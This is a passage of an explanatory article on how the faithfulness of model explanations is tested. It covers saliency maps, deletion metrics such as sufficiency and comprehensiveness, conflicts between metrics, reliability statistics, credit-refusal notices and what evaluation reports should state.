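The argument is right about usefulness, but usefulness doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose doctors alone are right about 70% of scans and a model is right about 90%. A persuasive explanation unrelated to the model's reasons could get the doctors to accept every answer, which would raise their accuracy to 90%. Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as a test of faithfulness because it can improve just from pairing convincing explanations with a good model. The doctors would also accept all of the model's mistakes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*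 therefore treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

### Adding a false explanation

A study of faithfulness needs a model whose cues the researchers know. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) nearly meets this requirement. It added "hint pixels" to the Breakout screen, and one agent came to rely on them. When people watched ordinary videos of this agent, 67.7% thought it mainly used the ball, but when they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 31 people.

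The maps helped people find the planted cue, but the study doesn't show that people could have recognised a false map. To test that, the researchers could have shown another group the same agent with a map that wrongly marked the ball. If those viewers had believed it, we would know that people can read a map without being able to tell whether it is faithful.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with a control of this kind. Participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions with a real explanation, with no explanation, or with a map that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier. Those given the uninformative map predicted the decisions less accurately than those given no explanation. The researchers also limited the role of prior knowledge by showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications in one task and, in another, using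 two plant families whose leaves people could not easily tell apart by shape.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recommends placebo or random explanations as a baseline, to offset people's tendency to like any explanation. Shymanski and colleagues agree about placebos but consider false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. They are right if the question is whether people learn more from an explanation than from a placebo. But a test of faithfulness needs a false explanation, because a placebo makes no claim about the model that could be wrong. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) likewise treats the correctness of an explanation as something an experimenter can vary.

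The false explanation should look as convincing as the real one, or people may reject it for its appearance. Suppose participants predict how a classifier will respond to edited images, and 60% of predictions are right without an explanation, 61% with a placebo, 80% with the real map and 45% with an equally tidy false one. The 35-point gap between the two maps then comes from their content. If both groups also rate their maps 4.2 out of 5, the ratings don't distinguish the faithful map from the false one.

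An explanation can be unfaithful even when the gap is large. If the warehouse robot in the earlier example responds to the door, people who are told that it responds to the green light will still predict every move correctly as long as the light works. Only a question about an open door with a broken light would expose the false explanation. But to mark the answers, the researchers must run the robot in that situation, and the result shows whether the explanation is false without any need for participants. People's predictions then show whether they understood the explanation.

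## Which test should be trusted when tests disagree?

Two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders without either being wrong. Suppose a model scores an input 0.6 if it contains feature a, feature b or both, and adds 0.4 if it contains feature c. An input with all three scores 1.0. One explanation of that score names only a, and another names only c.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
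|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

{a} does better on sufficiency because a alone supports more of the score than c alone. {c} does better on comprehensiveness because removing c lowers the score, while removing a does not, since b has the same effect. We know this model completely, so more data or a better replacement value would not change the result.

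Longer explanations have the same problem. {a, c} has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.4, while {a, b} has 0.4 and 0.6. Only the explanation naming all three features does best on both measures. Averaging the two measures would favour {c} over {a}, but only because we chose to weight them equally.

### Three choices behind a score

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures $F$ and $F'$ rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, some input and some pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ for which

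$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $e$ gets the better score on $F$. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another in this sense, using a model with four features that gives the full input a score of 20. Their infidelity test removes one feature at a time, and the other two measures use each attribution's top two features.

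| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better than the other on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20. One such reversal meets the definition, so the proof doesn't show how often these measures disagree on real models.

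Shanklin and colleagues trace the reversals to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts as favourable, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ rates the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Here are four of the eight:

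| Measure | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Random alterations | Score changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top features altered at random | Score changes in either direction | Mean |

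Comprehensiveness and the prediction gap can disagree when an explanation marks a word that counted against the prediction. Suppose the score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 whether we remove the word or alter it at random. Comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score falls, is then −0.3, a bad result, while the prediction gap, which measures the change in either direction, is 0.3, a good one. Comprehensiveness is the right measure if the explanation is meant to show that the word supported the prediction, and the prediction gap is the right one if it is meant to show only that the word mattered. We can't tell from a highlighted word alone which claim to test, which is why Shanklin and colleagues think the general demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies the claim.

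Their scheme describes how one fixed model responds to different inputs, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains a new model. To cover ROAR, the scheme would need another component to represent the change to the model. It therefore can't settle a conflict between a deletion test and a retraining test.

### Explaining a refusal of credit

The setting in which an explanation is used can decide some of these choices. A US lender that refuses an applicant must send a notice of the principal reasons, and the notice must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing these notices that was proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and lists the factors with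 the largest shares.

The bank's researchers used a strong reference profile in their illustration, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold instead. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. One example in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, so the choice is fairly clear in this setting.

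It gives no clear answer about factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

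Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect. Feature a has a comprehensiveness of 0 for the same reason. The lending rules don't specify how to treat joint effects, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Their analysis shows a lender or an auditor which choices need to be justified, but it can't always justify them.

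### When the measurement is at fault

Some disagreement is ordinary measurement error. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues looked for it with methods from psychological testing, where a test has to give consistent results before anyone can claim that it measures the right thing. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. Each image produces a ranking of the methods, and a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the rankings agree:

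$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and an alpha of 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for a deletion test that replaced 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, with the mean colour. Alpha fell to 0.29 when the test stopped after 20 pixels, and to 0.22 when it replaced 100 pixels with random colours.

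Alpha can be low even when the test is sound, because one attribution method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships. Even a perfect test would then rank the methods differently from image to image. Either way, a low alpha means that a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its map of the next image will be the best one.

Changing only the replacement value gives a more direct indication of error. In the deletion test, the gradient multiplied by the input came first when the mean colour replaced the deleted pixels, but SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, came first when random colours replaced them. Although both versions of the test removed the same pixels, their scores agreed only moderately across images, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.77 depending on the attribution method.

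The largest conflict appeared when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first. If a map is good, the model's score should then stay high for as long as possible. In this test the ranking of the methods reversed. The edge detector, which ignores the model, was among the best, and the gradient multiplied by the input was last. One cause was the replacement value. Edge-like maps assign low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

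Negative attributions were another cause of the disagreement. The test removed the most negative pixels first, and methods that produce negative scores did worse than random. On the 1,600 images that the network classified with at most 80% confidence, the same methods did better than random. This part of the conflict comes from an ambiguity in "least relevant" more than from measurement error. The term can mean the most negative score or the score closest to zero, and an evaluator has to choose between them before measuring anything.

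Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they say their results show only that such tests can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of their reliability checks for its own comparison of measures, but this applies their approach more than it replicates their findings.

### Can a test recognise a random explanation?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, checked tests for text models in a different way. They define a test's diagnosticity as

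$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

This is the probability that the test gives explanation $u$ a better score than $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. To estimate it, they took $u$ from an established attribution method and gave $v$ random scores. They used 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT (a transformer) and a convolutional network. These are the averages over the datasets:

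| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

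Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both fairly accurate and quick. The figures in the last row are very low because removing one word seldom changes a prediction, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. They don't mean that the test favours random explanations.

The experiment assumes that the established methods are more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if the random scores in each pair have less than a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being the more faithful ones, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ may not be small, given how often Basu and Chakraborty later found explanations losing to random ones. The experiment may also favor comprehensiveness, because one of the established methods scores each word by removing it and recording the change in output, which is close to what comprehensiveness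 measures. And an explanation can beat random scores without being very faithful, so the experiment doesn't help us choose between {a} and {c}.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) repeated the comparison with normalised versions of the two recommended tests. Comprehensiveness again scored higher than sufficiency, but the averages were much lower, at 0.394 and 0.349. New versions that account for the size of the importance scores reached 0.529 and 0.462. The tests still disagreed about which attribution methods were best.

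*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests faithfulness measures on pairs of models built so that it is known which one an explanation is faithful to. Each pair consists of two edited copies of a language model, made in the main experiments by adding false facts to the prompt. For example, one copy treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy. On four tasks of this general kind, all seven measures often failed to beat chance. Measures with continuous scores did better than yes-or-no measures, which fits Chan and colleagues' results. Because these tests used written explanations, the failures don't carry over directly to deletion tests of attributions, but the method of building pairs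 with a known answer could be applied to them.

### Matching the test to the question

If two tests measure different things, we don't have to trust one over the other in general. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that no single test captures every aspect of faithfulness, and they want researchers to choose tests that fit a stated aim.

To find out what a model used for one output, we should change the input and not retrain the model, because a retrained model is not the one that produced that output. Liu and colleagues explain in their guide to choosing measures that the replacement value should also fit the question. Suppose a lender's model uses income but ignores tax paid, and that either figure can be calculated from the other. If we replace each feature independently of the other, only income affects the output, which is true to the model. If we instead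 replace a missing income with a value that fits the tax paid, we get the original income back. Shapley values computed this way split the credit equally between the two features, although the model never used the tax figure. Liu and colleagues call this being true to the data and recommend it for scientific questions, such as which features of RNA sequences explain the response to a drug. Sarpong and Commey warn that even then an attribution doesn't show what causes what in the world without a separate causal model.

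ROAR and KAR are better suited to finding out what information a dataset contains. They are a poor guide to whether an explanation of the lender's model is faithful, because a retrained model can switch to a correlated feature. But if we want to know whether the lender needs to collect income at all, the retrained model's success without it is the right evidence.

To find out what decided an episode's outcome, we should replace the agent's actions at the highlighted steps and compare the result with a random control. A saliency map that passes a deletion test on every frame wouldn't show this, and neither would a successful clone.

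If an explanation is meant to help people with a task, the test has to measure how well its intended users do that task. Moshkovitz and colleagues also recommend automated scores shown to predict people's performance on the task, as a cheaper supplement to user studies. Only 12% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed ran user studies, while 44% compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

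Tests meant to answer the same question can still disagree. Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for conflicts between attribution methods that works equally well here. Applied to two tests, it checks that both score the same output and divide the input into the same units, then compares their replacement values, and then measures how much each result changes with more samples. The conflict is real only if it remains after these steps, and the honest response is then to report both results. It also helps to choose the test before seeing any scores, since a developer with five tests to pick from can probably find one that a poor explanation passes.

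### What a report must state

Readers can't work out why two results differ unless the researchers describe their tests in enough detail. A report should state:

- the claim under test, and whether the test used the original model, a fine-tuned copy or a new one
- the replacement value, preferably with results for at least two
- the result of a random control that removes pieces of the same size and shape
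- the number of features removed at each step, and where the test stopped
- the class scored, whether the score is a probability or a raw output, and how the ranking treats negative attributions
- the number of random seeds, and the uncertainty of the result

The choice of which class to score is easy to overlook, but it can change which method does better. In the breast MRI study, averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all classes was enough to make it perform worse than a plain attention map.

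Test reports should give both the confidence interval for the average score and the spread of scores across individual images. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals because there were 10,000 images, but the scores of individual images varied widely. The confidence interval is relevant to someone choosing a method for a large collection of images, while someone relying on the map for a single image needs to know the spread.
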